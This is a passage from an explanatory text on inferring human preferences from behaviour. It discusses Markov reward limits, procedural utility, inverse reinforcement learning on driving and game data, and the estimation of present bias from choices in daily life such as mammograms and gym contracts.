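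But this reward also implies that the walker never wants to stop. Given time for 20 steps, she would take all 20. Most people who like a walk before lunch want one of a reasonable length. Suppose each of the first eight steps is worth 0.5 to her and each later step −0.5. The 8-step detour is then better than both the direct road and a 10-step route. But the value of a step now depends on how far she has already walked, which her position on the map doesn't show.

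A taste for variety depends on the past in the same way. If donuts are always worth 6, and the cafe is worth 14 the day after donuts but 5 the day after the cafe, the person will alternate. A softmax model with fixed utilities predicts even odds for tomorrow, as it did for the person who changed favourites after 50 lunches, but here today's lunch determines tomorrow's.

### The last piece of fruit

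In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing. He distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is what a person ends up with, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how it came about. His example is a guest who would like some fruit but declines the last piece in the bowl, though she would take one if there were two.

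This looks inconsistent to an observer who records only whether she ends up with fruit. She prefers fruit to nothing when the bowl holds two pieces, but prefers nothing when it holds one. Under the usual rules of consistent preference, removing a piece she was going to leave anyway shouldn't reverse her choice.

Suppose someone takes fruit 95% of the time when the bowl holds several pieces and 5% of the time when it holds one. If the two situations are equally common, she takes fruit half the time overall. A softmax model whose only feature is whether she gets fruit will infer that she is indifferent to it and chooses at random. With α = 1, her choices fit a value of 2.94 for the fruit and a penalty of 5.88 for taking the last piece. Knowing her option set wouldn't correct the mistake, because she saw the last piece, could reach it and thought about taking it.

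Her choices are consistent once the outcomes include what is left in the bowl. She most prefers to take a piece of fruit and leave some for others, then to take none, and least prefers to take the last piece. Sen also counts who chooses as part of the process, which matters if an assistant starts choosing for her. She might be delighted if the host put the last piece on her plate, but embarrassed if her own assistant took it for her.

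### Evidence that procedures matter

People seem to care about process in more important matters than fruit, too. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) define *procedural utility* as the well-being people gain from living and acting under particular procedures, apart from the results. They trace it to needs for autonomy, connection with others and a sense of competence.

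One study they describe used more than 6,000 interviews with residents of Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens much more say through initiatives and referendums than others do. People in cantons with stronger participation rights reported higher life satisfaction, including foreigners, who live with the results of the votes but can't take part in them. After allowing for income, employment and other differences, the effect was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners. If both groups benefit equally from the results, about two thirds of the citizens' gain comes from the right to participate. That may be an overestimate, since voters probably choose policies that suit citizens better than foreigners.

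The evidence on unpopular facilities, such as nuclear waste sites, is harder to explain for an observer who infers preferences from responses to incentives. Frey and colleagues report that offering money to villagers living near a site reduced their support for it. An observer whose model assigns reward only to money and the facility must conclude that the villagers dislike money. Frey and colleagues think that people see such offers as bribes, and that compensation works better if it addresses a specific concern, such as soundproofing for homes near an airport. The villagers may also have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, which would be a change in their beliefs rather than a value they placed on procedure.

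*Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* reports that people's preferences can reverse when the same outcome comes from inaction instead of action.

Frey and colleagues accept that all of these are outcomes if "outcome" means anything a person values, but they point out that economists' models usually contain only results such as income. Similarly, the mathematics of preference inference allows a reward for having a say or for leaving the last apple, but a program can infer such a reward only if its states and actions record these things.

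### A task that no Markov reward can express

How much can a reward express if it depends only on the present? Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study this question by defining a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies, which should all score better than every other policy.
- A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- A ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express a task such as reaching the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, getting to a halfway point in under 20.

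For each kind of task, they prove that there are cases no Markov reward captures. One is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another, with only two states and two actions, requires the agent to choose a different action in each state.

The two-state case amounts to a taste for variety. Suppose someone eats lunch and dinner out, each time at the cafe or the donut shop, and where they have lunch doesn't limit where they can have dinner. They want one meal at each place and don't mind the order. A Markov reward that doesn't record lunch has four numbers to work with, one for each place at each meal. Whatever those numbers are,

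(cafe lunch + donut dinner) + (donut lunch + cafe dinner) = (cafe lunch + cafe dinner) + (donut lunch + donut dinner)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. The left side is the combined value of the two varied days, and the right side is that of the two repetitive days. If both varied days have the highest possible value, then so must both repetitive ones. No choice of numbers can make only the varied days best.

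An observer may not notice the problem, because a single pattern of behaviour is easy to fit. If the person always has lunch at the cafe and donuts for dinner, a reward for the cafe at lunch and for donuts at dinner explains every meal. The mistake appears when circumstances change. If a colleague brings donuts for lunch one day, an assistant with this reward will still order donuts for dinner, even though the person now wants the cafe.

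Abel and colleagues also show that even when some reward can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. This weakens the case for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour.

It's harder to say how often this matters. Abel and his co-authors drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, these proportions are weak evidence of how many human wants have this form. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, but it needs a statement of the task, which an observer of behaviour doesn't have.

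### Writing history into the state

The standard reply is that the state was badly chosen. If the state at dinner includes what the person had for lunch, a Markov reward can favour donuts after the cafe and the cafe after donuts. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this reply succeeds. They start with preferences over whole histories, including gambles between them. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, there is a utility u for every history. The reward for the latest event t after a history h can then be the utility it adds:

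r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

For the lover of variety, a cafe lunch has a reward of 14. After that lunch, a donut dinner adds 6, for a total of 20, and a second cafe meal adds 5, for a total of 19. After a donut lunch, a cafe dinner has a reward of 14.

So a history-based reward always exists for someone who satisfies those axioms, but calculating it generally requires a complete memory of what has happened. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, an earlier event may never reverse which of two later courses of events the person prefers. It may reduce how much they care about the difference, but only by the same factor for every pair. A taste for variety violates the axiom, because what someone eats for lunch can reverse which dinner they prefer.

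A wish for a predictable total can violate it too. Suppose a person receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. Someone who cares enough about certainty will choose the opposite of what they received, so that the total is always 1. This is easy to fix, because the state only has to record the first payment.

Writing in more of the past soon becomes expensive. Take a map with 100 squares, three restaurants and four possible moves at each step:

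| What the state records about the past, besides the present square | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Yesterday's lunch | 300 |
| The number of steps so far, up to 20 | 2,100 |
| The last 7 lunches, in order | 218,700 |
| Every move so far, up to 20, from a fixed start | about 1.5 trillion |
| The last 30 lunches, in order | about 20 quadrillion |

Besides the difficulty of planning, the observer has too little data. There are 2,187 possible sequences of seven lunches. A person would need six years to eat that many lunches, and would still repeat some sequences and never produce others.

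The short summaries in the table avoid this problem. A step counter is enough for the person who wants a walk of a certain length, and a record of yesterday's lunch is enough for the person who tires of the cafe after one visit. But before fitting the model, the analyst has to know which summary the person's values depend on. An analyst who includes only yesterday's lunch will still misread the guest who leaves the last piece of fruit. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of 20 yes-or-no facts about the past, and including all 20 multiplies the number of states by about a million.

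Recording the whole past in the state would avoid the choice, but then no state ever occurs twice. The reward function can then fit any behaviour, like the one in which the smoker wanted to smoke every cigarette they smoked and skip every one they skipped. It could explain Alice's turn at the donut shop as a wish to eat donuts after setting out for the cafe. To learn anything from behaviour, the observer has to assume that most of the past doesn't matter.

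Another approach keeps the state unchanged and uses several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the two meals, one reward could count visits to the cafe and another visits to the donut shop, with a requirement that each average at least one per day. This rules out always eating both meals at the same place, and the state doesn't need to record where the person had lunch. But a person who tossed a coin at each meal would also average one visit to each place per day, and would eat the same thing twice on half of all days. Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

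### When a means looks like an end

Leaving out history can also make an observer infer that someone values an activity for its own sake when they don't. The person who works through 99 boring days to reach a goal on day 100 values each day's work only for its contribution to the goal. If the state counts the days completed, the observer can place the whole reward on reaching the goal after 99 days of work. Without that count, or something equivalent, the model can't connect the earlier days to the last one. The simplest remaining explanation is a reward for working, which is wrong even though it fits the person's behavior on 99% of the days.

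Counting correct predictions is a crude test, so suppose the observer instead compares the probability that each theory gives to the whole record. If the wrong theory gives a 99% chance of work on every day, it gives the record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. Suppose the right theory predicts the last day with certainty but gives work on the other days a lower probability, because it doesn't specify how the person copes with boredom. It does better than the wrong theory only if that probability is above 94.5% for each day. For a goal that takes 999 days of work, if the wrong theory gives a 99.9% chance of work on every day, the threshold rises to 99.2%. This supports Steinhardt and Evans's point that longer plans make the inference more fragile.

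The available records make the goal of such a plan even harder to infer. Steinhardt and Evans note that researchers usually have short snapshots of many people, and much less often a long record of one person. An observer who watched 1,000 people for a day each, all at different points in such a plan, would see about 990 of them doing something boring and would see nothing linking the work to a goal. Companies that follow individuals for years mostly see what they do online. Their records might show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia every evening, but not the exam or the internship that followed.

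Changing the circumstances halfway through would reveal more than a longer record. Three people who would all work for 99 days could respond quite differently:

| What the person values | If the goal becomes impossible on day 50 | If someone offers to hand them the goal on day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Carries on | Accepts, and carries on with the task |
| The goal | Stops | Accepts, and stops working |
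| Reaching the goal through their own work | Stops | Declines, and carries on |

The third person might be training for a marathon or writing a novel. The work is a means for this person too, but the goal is what Sen calls a comprehensive outcome, which includes how the result is reached, so getting the result without the work would not count. An assistant that correctly inferred that this person doesn't enjoy the daily work might offer to finish the novel for them, which would defeat their goal.

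## Fitting rewards to recorded routes, driving and games

The team that built the restaurant model planned to run its algorithms on records of real choices and compare the results with people's own judgements of what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $227,212 for the work. By September 2016, according to Kumar, the project had produced its two papers, the online textbook and some talks. Two further projects were under way, one on predicting people's considered judgements from signals that are easier to collect and one on human feedback for learning programs. None of this work fitted a model to recorded behaviour, and the survey subjects had judged fictional walkers, not themselves. The team doesn't seem to have published either part of the planned test since then.

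Other researchers have fitted rewards to real movement, mostly on roads. A road network is one of the closest everyday equivalents to a grid world, with a map, known rules and a destination. It also suits the team's question, since the grant proposal's example of imperfect planning was that people often choose worse routes than Google Maps because they can't compare as many paths.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

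An early attempt came from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted a method that could cope with noisy and imperfect driving data. Their model gives a probability to each whole route:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward along the route)

If each minute of driving has a reward of −0.5, a 10-minute route is e (about 2.7) times as likely as a 12-minute one. Of the many probability distributions that would match the drivers' average use of each kind of road, this one has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest other assumptions.

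Ziebart's model differs from one that chooses each turn by softmax. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin with the same left turn. If noise is added separately at each turn, half the drivers go left and then split again, so those two routes get a probability of 25% each and the third gets 50%. Ziebart's model gives each route a probability of one third. The restaurant model adds noise at each turn, so fitting the two models to the same drivers' routes could produce different rewards.

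In a companion paper from the same year, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the team fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. They tested how well the model predicted a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination from only part of the route.

The last of these predictions resembles guessing which restaurant a walker is heading to. Suppose a taxi is equally likely to be going to the airport or the stadium. If 60% of airport trips start along the river and only 10% of stadium trips do, the probability that a taxi on the river road is going to the airport is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. We can check this guess, unlike a guess about a walker's preferences, because the record shows where the trip ended. But the passenger usually picks the destination, so a correct guess is no evidence of what the driver wants.

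The route is better evidence about the driver, but it is still ambiguous. A driver who avoids traffic may dislike it, or may want to reach the next fare sooner. Drivers with these different motives might take the same roads all week and then behave quite differently on a day off. The taxi study tests whether a fitted reward predicts driving, so it can't show which motive a driver has.

### A hundred million trips

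*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applies the same general approach to the world's roads, with hundreds of millions of states. It fits a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust describe this function as capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* explains why this was hard. The program has to solve a planning problem every time it adjusts the reward. It also has to consider every reasonable route between the start and end of each trip, so the researchers couldn't divide the map into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area. They compressed the road network, spread the regions over many processors, and found better starting values for the calculation.

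They also combined two planners. One allows for random variation in people's choices and handles a set number of steps. The other, which needs less computation, simply finds the best route for the rest. A version with a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon. The horizon is mainly there to save computation, and the second planner still plans all the way to the destination, so this result doesn't show that drivers think ten steps ahead.

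The main result is a 16–24% relative improvement in route quality, which Google Research measures as the share of recorded trips that exactly match the route the system suggests. If 50% of trips had matched before, 58–62% would match afterwards. A suggestion that differs from the actual trip by a single block counts as a failure.

This is a demanding test of prediction because there are so many possible routes. But the measure treats whatever the traveller did as correct. If someone commutes on a slow road out of habit, the system scores a point for suggesting that road and nothing for suggesting a faster one the person would have preferred. So the measure can't detect the kind of mistake described in the grant proposal, where people plan worse than a computer. Some travellers may also have been following directions from an app, in which case their trips partly record the app's advice.

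The system takes several things as given that an observer of a whole life would have to infer:

- The trip's start and destination are part of the data. The model explains how people get to a place, and the reasons for going there don't come into it.
- The map supplies the transition function. As with the driver on the school run, the fitted reward can absorb whatever the map leaves out, such as a locked gate.
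- One reward function has to serve for many travellers. If half of them take the scenic road 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a model that can't tell them apart will infer that travellers are indifferent to scenery, which is true of none of them.

None of this is a serious fault in a system that suggests routes. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL researchers mostly want to train capable programs from human examples, while economists want to know how people would respond to a new policy and whether it would leave them better off. A reward that includes the effect of a locked gate as if it were a preference may be good enough for the first purpose but not the second.

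### Crossing the road with a keyboard

A record of trips does not show how far ahead each traveller was thinking. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer this, along with a reward, from how people played two computer games.

In the first game, 52 adults used the keyboard to guide a figure across roads within 30 seconds. They earned points for moving forward and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points if a car hit them, depending on the car's colour. They played 5,803 rounds in total. The data for the second game came from a driving study that Lee and colleagues published in 2024. Its 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway and earned points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed.

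Standard IRL assumes that a player takes account of all future rewards. Kim and his co-authors instead trained four planners for each participant, all with the same reward but with different depths of foresight. In the crossing game the planners add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and in the highway game over 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each planner uses a learned estimate for the value of everything after that. A further network, called a *router*, then decides how much weight each planner gets in each situation:

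P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × P_h(a | s)

Here p(h | s) is the weight on depth h in state s, and P_h is the planner with that depth. In the crossing game, for instance, when a car was close by, the two shallow planners waited about 37% of the time and the two deep ones about 23%. If the router gives the shallow pair 70% of the weight, the combined model waits 0.7 × 37% + 0.3 × 23%, or about 33% of the time.

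The researchers tested the model on street layouts and traffic scenarios that they had kept out of the training data. Accuracy is the share of moments at which the action the model considers most likely is the one the person took:

| | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying the actions, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
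| Always predicting the most common action | about 41% | about 79% |

In the first two rows, modelling foresight adds nine or ten points. The last row gives the score for a constant guess, calculated from how often participants took each action. In the highway test, participants left the controls alone at 79.4% of the moments, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have beaten both reward models. In the crossing game, the new model does much better than a constant guess, but worse than a program that copies actions without inferring any reward.

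A program can predict most keystrokes and still play the game badly, so Kim and colleagues also let each model play the crossing game by itself. Participants got across in 52% of the test rounds. Standard IRL's success rate was 27 percentage points higher, the new model's was 8 points higher, and the copying program's was 14 points lower. The reward may therefore add something that copying misses, but the researchers caution against using success rates to rank the models, because each person had only eight test rounds.

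All these tests take place within the same game. Observing the same people on a real street would be a stronger test of prediction. We have good reason to expect them to behave differently there, since 72% of rounds in the highway game ended in a collision.

### What the depth of foresight measures

The highway data came from a study about measurement. According to Kim and colleagues, estimates from standard laboratory tasks often correlate weakly with people's self-reports and can change between sessions. Lee's team found that self-reported impulsivity was more strongly related to performance in the driving game than to traditional laboratory measures. If the new model's depth of foresight also correlated with such traits, that would be some evidence that it measures something about the person and not just the game.

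Kim and colleagues tested whether *depth variability* (how much a participant's inferred depth varies with the situation) was related to scores on an anxiety questionnaire. They also tested whether *depth shift* (the change in depth when a vehicle is near) was related to questionnaire scores for motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking.

| | Correlation | Allowing for game score |
|---|---|---|
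| Depth variability and anxiety, crossing | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
| Depth shift and impulsivity, crossing | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Depth shift and impulsivity, highway | 0.290 (p = 0.048) | 0.423 (p = 0.003) |

These correlations are modest. Squaring −0.295 shows that participants' anxiety ranking accounts for about 9% of the variation in their depth-variability ranking. Even the largest correlation in the table accounts for only about 18%.

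The two results for impulsivity have opposite signs. The authors reconcile them by saying that participants on average planned less far ahead near a vehicle in the crossing game and further ahead in the highway game, and that more impulsive people made the same shift more strongly. That fits the data, but it isn't obvious why impulsive drivers would plan further ahead when they get close to a car.

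The anxiety result depends heavily on how long the researchers trained the router. They report results for 500 steps, and their appendix gives other lengths:

| Length of router training | Average error on test rounds | Correlation with anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, when validation error stopped falling | 1.500 | −0.082 |
| 250 steps | 1.531 | −0.130 |
| 500 steps (reported) | 1.579 | −0.295 |
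| 1,000 steps | 1.675 | −0.296 |
| 10,000 steps | 2.197 | −0.339 |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual action. An error of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22%, and an error of 2.2 to about 11%. So the correlation with anxiety gets stronger as the predictions get worse. Kim and colleagues chose 500 steps without using the questionnaires. Among the lengths that predicted better than giving every planner equal weight, they took the one whose depth measures agreed best when they retrained the model from different random starting points. This rule is reasonable, but so is choosing the version that predicts best, which would have shown almost no relationship with anxiety.

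They also simulated players to check what the measure detects. Some had a fixed mix of depths in every situation, so their true depth variability was zero. The method still estimated their variability at about half of what it should have found in players whose depth did change, and the correlation with anxiety was −0.24. A correlation of this size could therefore come from differences in people's usual depth, even if anxious people adjust their depth to the situation as much as anyone else.

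The highway measure is also unstable. When the researchers trained the model three times on the same data, participants' rankings by depth shift had an average correlation of only about 0.2 between runs. They averaged the three runs, which helps, but the measure would still be a poor basis for conclusions about any one person.

It's also unclear whether "depth" measures how far ahead someone thinks. A planner with a depth of 2 still uses its learned estimate of everything that comes later. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were exact, the planner would judge actions the same way on average whatever its depth. The planners differ because their estimates are imperfect, so the inferred depth partly reflects how a neural network learns from limited data. They call depth a proxy for foresight, and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure, which should make people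 plan less far ahead. That would test the measure better than another questionnaire would. Having the same people play both games would also help, by showing whether someone who plans far ahead on foot also does so when driving.

### The reward in the games

The games only partly test the inferred reward. The researchers know what earned points, but they also supplied some of the reward themselves, so the program didn't have to infer that players wanted to avoid collisions. During training, they gave each planner an extra reward at the end of a round. In the crossing game this was up to 100 for getting across, down to −100 for being hit and −10 for running out of time. In the highway game it was −50 for a collision.

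The inferred reward resembles a preference in some ways. In the crossing game, the researchers divided situations into ten kinds, according to whether the player was on a road and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. This pattern fits people who want to get across but sometimes have to wait for a gap.

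The researchers compared the rewards inferred by the standard method and the new one, and found average correlations of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game, so the result doesn't depend too much on which method is used. Both methods could still be wrong about the participants in the same way, and Kim and colleagues state that they don't treat the inferred reward as the true one or apply it to other environments.

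The points aren't a perfect standard either. A participant may care about the score, the bonus of up to about $3.60 in the crossing game, finishing the session, or the fun of driving too fast, and researchers would have had to ask which. None of these studies seems to have compared an inferred reward with what its own drivers, travellers or players said they wanted, which was the second half of what the grant had promised. They test prediction, and Kim and colleagues also make a start on measurement, but they leave the claim about values untested.

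### Two hours of many lives

The crossing study took one and a half to two hours of each participant's time. Its data, like most of the available data, are snapshots. Long records of the same people, which economists call panel data, are expensive to collect. Participants have to agree to years of observation and keep cooperating, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Companies already hold long records, but removing names to protect privacy also removes the link between a person's trips.

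A snapshot of people's behavior can hide even simple facts about their preferences. Suppose 10% of commuters take the scenic road on any given morning. The same people might take it every day because they love the view, or everyone might take it about once in ten days for a change. Data from a single morning can't distinguish these cases, however many commuters it covers. Following the same people for a second morning would, because 10% would take the scenic road both times in the first case and only about 1% in the second.

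Two mornings of recorded trips aren't enough to reveal a long-term plan. A driver might avoid a toll road for four years because she is saving for a deposit on a house. On each trip she gives up 15 minutes to save a few dollars, so a route model will infer that she puts a low value on her time. A one-year record that starts at a random point in those four years has only about a one in four chance of including the day she buys the house. If it does, the observer will see her start using the toll road and may well conclude that her preferences have changed.

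Even a complete record of her driving would not show the savings account that explains it. To infer her plan, an observer would also need to see her finances and know how much she was willing to give up each month for a house she would get years later.

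## Estimating present bias from choices in daily life

The driver who avoids a toll road while saving for a house gives up time now for something she will get years later. Economists use *dynamic discrete choice* models to estimate how people make such trade-offs. "Dynamic" means today's choice affects tomorrow's situation, and "discrete" means the person picks from a list of options, such as buying a car or not. According to Rawat and Rust, this work began in the 1980s, more than a decade before IRL.

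These models use the same softmax formula as IRL, and the noise represents reasons that the observer can't see. In the closest version of IRL, the person instead gets an extra reward for varying their choices. Kang proves that the two models give the same choice probabilities for the same reward function and discount factor if the hidden reasons change the value of each option by random amounts that follow a Gumbel distribution and the extra reward has the matching size. In that case, an observer couldn't tell the two models apart from a record of choices, however long it was.

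Economists mostly use these models to predict how people will respond to new policies, so they sometimes test such predictions directly. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. But most of these models assume that people plan consistently, and Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise perfectly. Estimates of present bias relax the assumption of consistent planning.

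### Beta and delta

For this purpose, economists usually replace the hyperbolic formula with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of

βδᵗ

Here δ (delta) is a discount factor that applies once for every period of delay, while β (beta) applies only once to anything in the future, however long the delay. A person whose β is 1 discounts exponentially, and a person with a lower β is *present-biased*.

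In the earlier choice between 10 units now and 15 next week, someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 values the 15 at 9 and takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by another 25 weeks, β reduces both by the same factor, so the person prefers the 15. Hyperbolic discounting produced the same reversal.

However, β does not affect a choice between two future rewards. The naive walker gave in at the fork, one step before the donut shop. If each step counts as a period, β would affect a quasi-hyperbolic walker's choice only at the counter.

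The length of a period therefore matters a lot. Take someone who in fact discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per week, and choose β and δ to match the weights this person gives to the next two periods:

| Length of a period | Weight one period away | Weight two periods away | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| One week | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Four weeks | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

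The same person looks almost unbiased in daily data and extremely biased in monthly data. So if β is lower in a study of yearly check-ups than in one of weekly shopping, this doesn't by itself show that people are more biased about their health than about their groceries.

### Why choices alone don't reveal patience

Economists often assume a discount factor instead of estimating one, because a record of choices can fit any value. For example, suppose a household can buy a treated bed net today, and the net will be worth 4 units next season, when the mosquitoes come. Under softmax with α = 1, the logarithm of the odds of buying is

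log odds = u + βδ × 4

where u is the present utility of buying compared with not buying, which is negative because the net costs money. If 27% of households buy one, the log odds are −1. Many combinations of patience and present utility fit this figure:

| βδ | u | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Households ignore next season, and paying for the net hardly bothers them |
| 0.5 | −3 | Households give next season half weight, and paying bothers them more |
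| 1 | −5 | Households care about next season as much as today, and paying bothers them a lot |

Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that this problem is general for exponential discounters. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) extend the proof to present bias in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Even with the utility of one option fixed at zero in every state, for any β and δ there is exactly one set of utilities for the other options that reproduces the person's choices.

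Rawat and Rust mention a reward that shows how little an observer can learn about a person's patience from their choices. If the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model always fits perfectly. With this reward, the expected value of the future is zero in every state, so the discount factor only multiplies zero and could take any value.

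### Changing the future but not the present

To estimate patience, the observer needs a variable that changes a person's future prospects without affecting their present utility. Economists call the assumption that a variable meets this condition an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes the variable from present utility.

A forecast of a bad mosquito season might qualify, because it raises the value of a net next season from 4 to 8 without changing the price of the net or the trouble of buying it today. If the share of households that buy rises from 27% to 73%, the log odds rise by 2. Since the future benefit rose by 4, βδ must be 2/4 = 0.5, which matches only the middle row of the table. If the forecast had made no difference to purchases, βδ would be 0.

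Besides the exclusion restriction, this calculation requires the observer to know what the net will be worth. Abbring and colleagues work out future values partly from what people choose in the final period, when there is no future left to consider. The households must also believe the forecast. If they expected the net to be worth only 6, the benefit they expected rose by 2, and the true value of βδ is 1. If buying a net after a frightening forecast also brought peace of mind worth 1 unit on the same day, the exclusion restriction would be false and βδ would be 0.25.

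Choices over two periods identify only the product of β and δ. A product of 0.5 could mean that households are heavily present-biased but otherwise patient (β = 0.5, δ = 1), or that they have no present bias and halve the value of a reward with every season of delay (β = 1, δ = 0.5). A third period can distinguish these cases. Suppose households can also order a window screen today that will protect them only in the season after next. A reward that far away has a weight of βδ². If a similar test shows that this weight is also 0.5, then δ is 1 and β is 0.5. If the weight is 0.25, then δ is 0.5 and β is 1.

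In most real problems, people make further choices in between, and how they expect to choose also depends on β. Abbring and colleagues prove that, leaving aside some special cases, two exclusion restrictions still narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs. That number can be large, and its upper limit is the square of the number of states if there is no final period.

Even when only one pair of β and δ is possible, estimating it is hard. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Their method recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. But when they drew 100 random datasets, the estimates spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4, which also includes the pair β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. Both pairs give the same weight to a reward one period away, but they differ over longer delays, which would matter for pension advice.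 For a reward ten periods away, the weight is about 0.0008 under the true pair and 0.054 under the other, nearly 70 times as much.

They also fitted an exponential model to choices made by the present-biased agents. It gave a single discount factor of 0.40, the product of the true values, so a researcher who didn't allow for present bias would have concluded that the agents were simply very impatient.

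### Four brands of margarine

Abbring and colleagues then applied the method to American households' purchases of margarine. Shoppers can become attached to a brand by buying it, so a shopper who thinks ahead should be wary of starting to buy one that is usually expensive. The exclusion restriction is that the price of one brand doesn't affect how much a shopper gets out of buying another. But that price helps predict what the brand will cost next week, so it affects how attractive it is to become attached to either brand.

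In earlier work on the same data, Daljord, Dubé and Kong estimated an exponential discount factor of 0.41 per week. At that rate, a reward four weeks away would be worth less than 3% of the same reward today, and nobody who discounted everything like this would save for a house. If the exponential model again estimated something close to βδ, a weekly δ near 1 and a β of about 0.4 would account for the result. But perhaps shoppers just don't think about how this week's margarine will affect what they like next week, which can lead to much the same choices as considering the effect and not caring about it.

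The posted version of the paper leaves out the estimates of β and δ for margarine because the data are proprietary and the results haven't been cleared for release. But its introduction reports that the two numbers were hard to separate here too, even though there were 3,400 pairs of states that could serve as exclusion restrictions and the method needs only two.

### Naive and sophisticated patients

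The method that Abbring and colleagues propose assumes that people are sophisticated. Other studies try to estimate naivety as well, which adds another unknown.

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, model women's decisions about having a mammogram to see how far present bias and naivety explain why too few have one. A made-up example shows why present bias and naivety are hard to tell apart. Suppose the time and discomfort of a mammogram count as −5 on the day, and the later benefit counts as 8. With β = 0.6 (present bias) and δ = 1 (no long-run discounting), going today is worth −5 + 0.6 × 8 = −0.2, while going next year is worth 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 1.8.

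A naive woman puts it off each year, certain that she will go the next. A sophisticated woman knows that she wouldn't go next year either, so waiting is worth 0 to her, which is still better than the −0.2 from going now. Neither ever goes, so their medical records would be identical, even though only the naive woman has a false belief about herself.

Fang and Wang relied on exclusion restrictions to separate these quantities. Abbring and Daljord later showed that Fang and Wang's main proof that this works is incorrect and incomplete, but the estimates aren't necessarily wrong. Abbring and colleagues think that the data may well determine the parameters of the mammography model, and they are more confident that this is true of a similar 2017 study of welfare benefits by M. Chan.

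They also discuss a model by Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi of the demand for insecticide-treated nets. It has three periods and allows people to be partly naive, meaning that they foresee only some of their bias. Mahajan and his co-authors prove that a particular set of exclusion restrictions is enough to determine these time preferences. This result is stronger than the finite list of pairs that Abbring and colleagues obtain, but it covers fewer situations.

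All of these studies have to extract people's expectations about themselves from what they do. It would be easier to ask.

### Members who overestimate their visits

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, had records of both contracts and attendance for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At the two larger clubs, members could choose between three ways of paying:

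- A monthly contract for $70 to $85, which renewed automatically until the member cancelled.
- An annual contract for the price of ten months, which expired at the end of the year.
- A charge of $12 per visit, or $100 for a pass that covered ten visits.

Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17 when they could have paid $10. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying per visit. On average they lost about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid the club over their membership.

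The $80 monthly contract is cheaper than the ten-visit pass only for someone who goes more than eight times a month. An observer who saw only the contracts and assumed accurate planning would wrongly conclude that members went at least twice a week, and might then infer that they enjoyed exercise, or valued its benefits, much more than their attendance suggests.

The members' forecasts explain the choice better. They predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. At 9.5 visits, an $80 contract works out at $8.42 a visit, which is a good deal. The gap doesn't seem limited to these clubs. New members of another gym planned to go three times a week, but by the end of their second month they were going about once a week.

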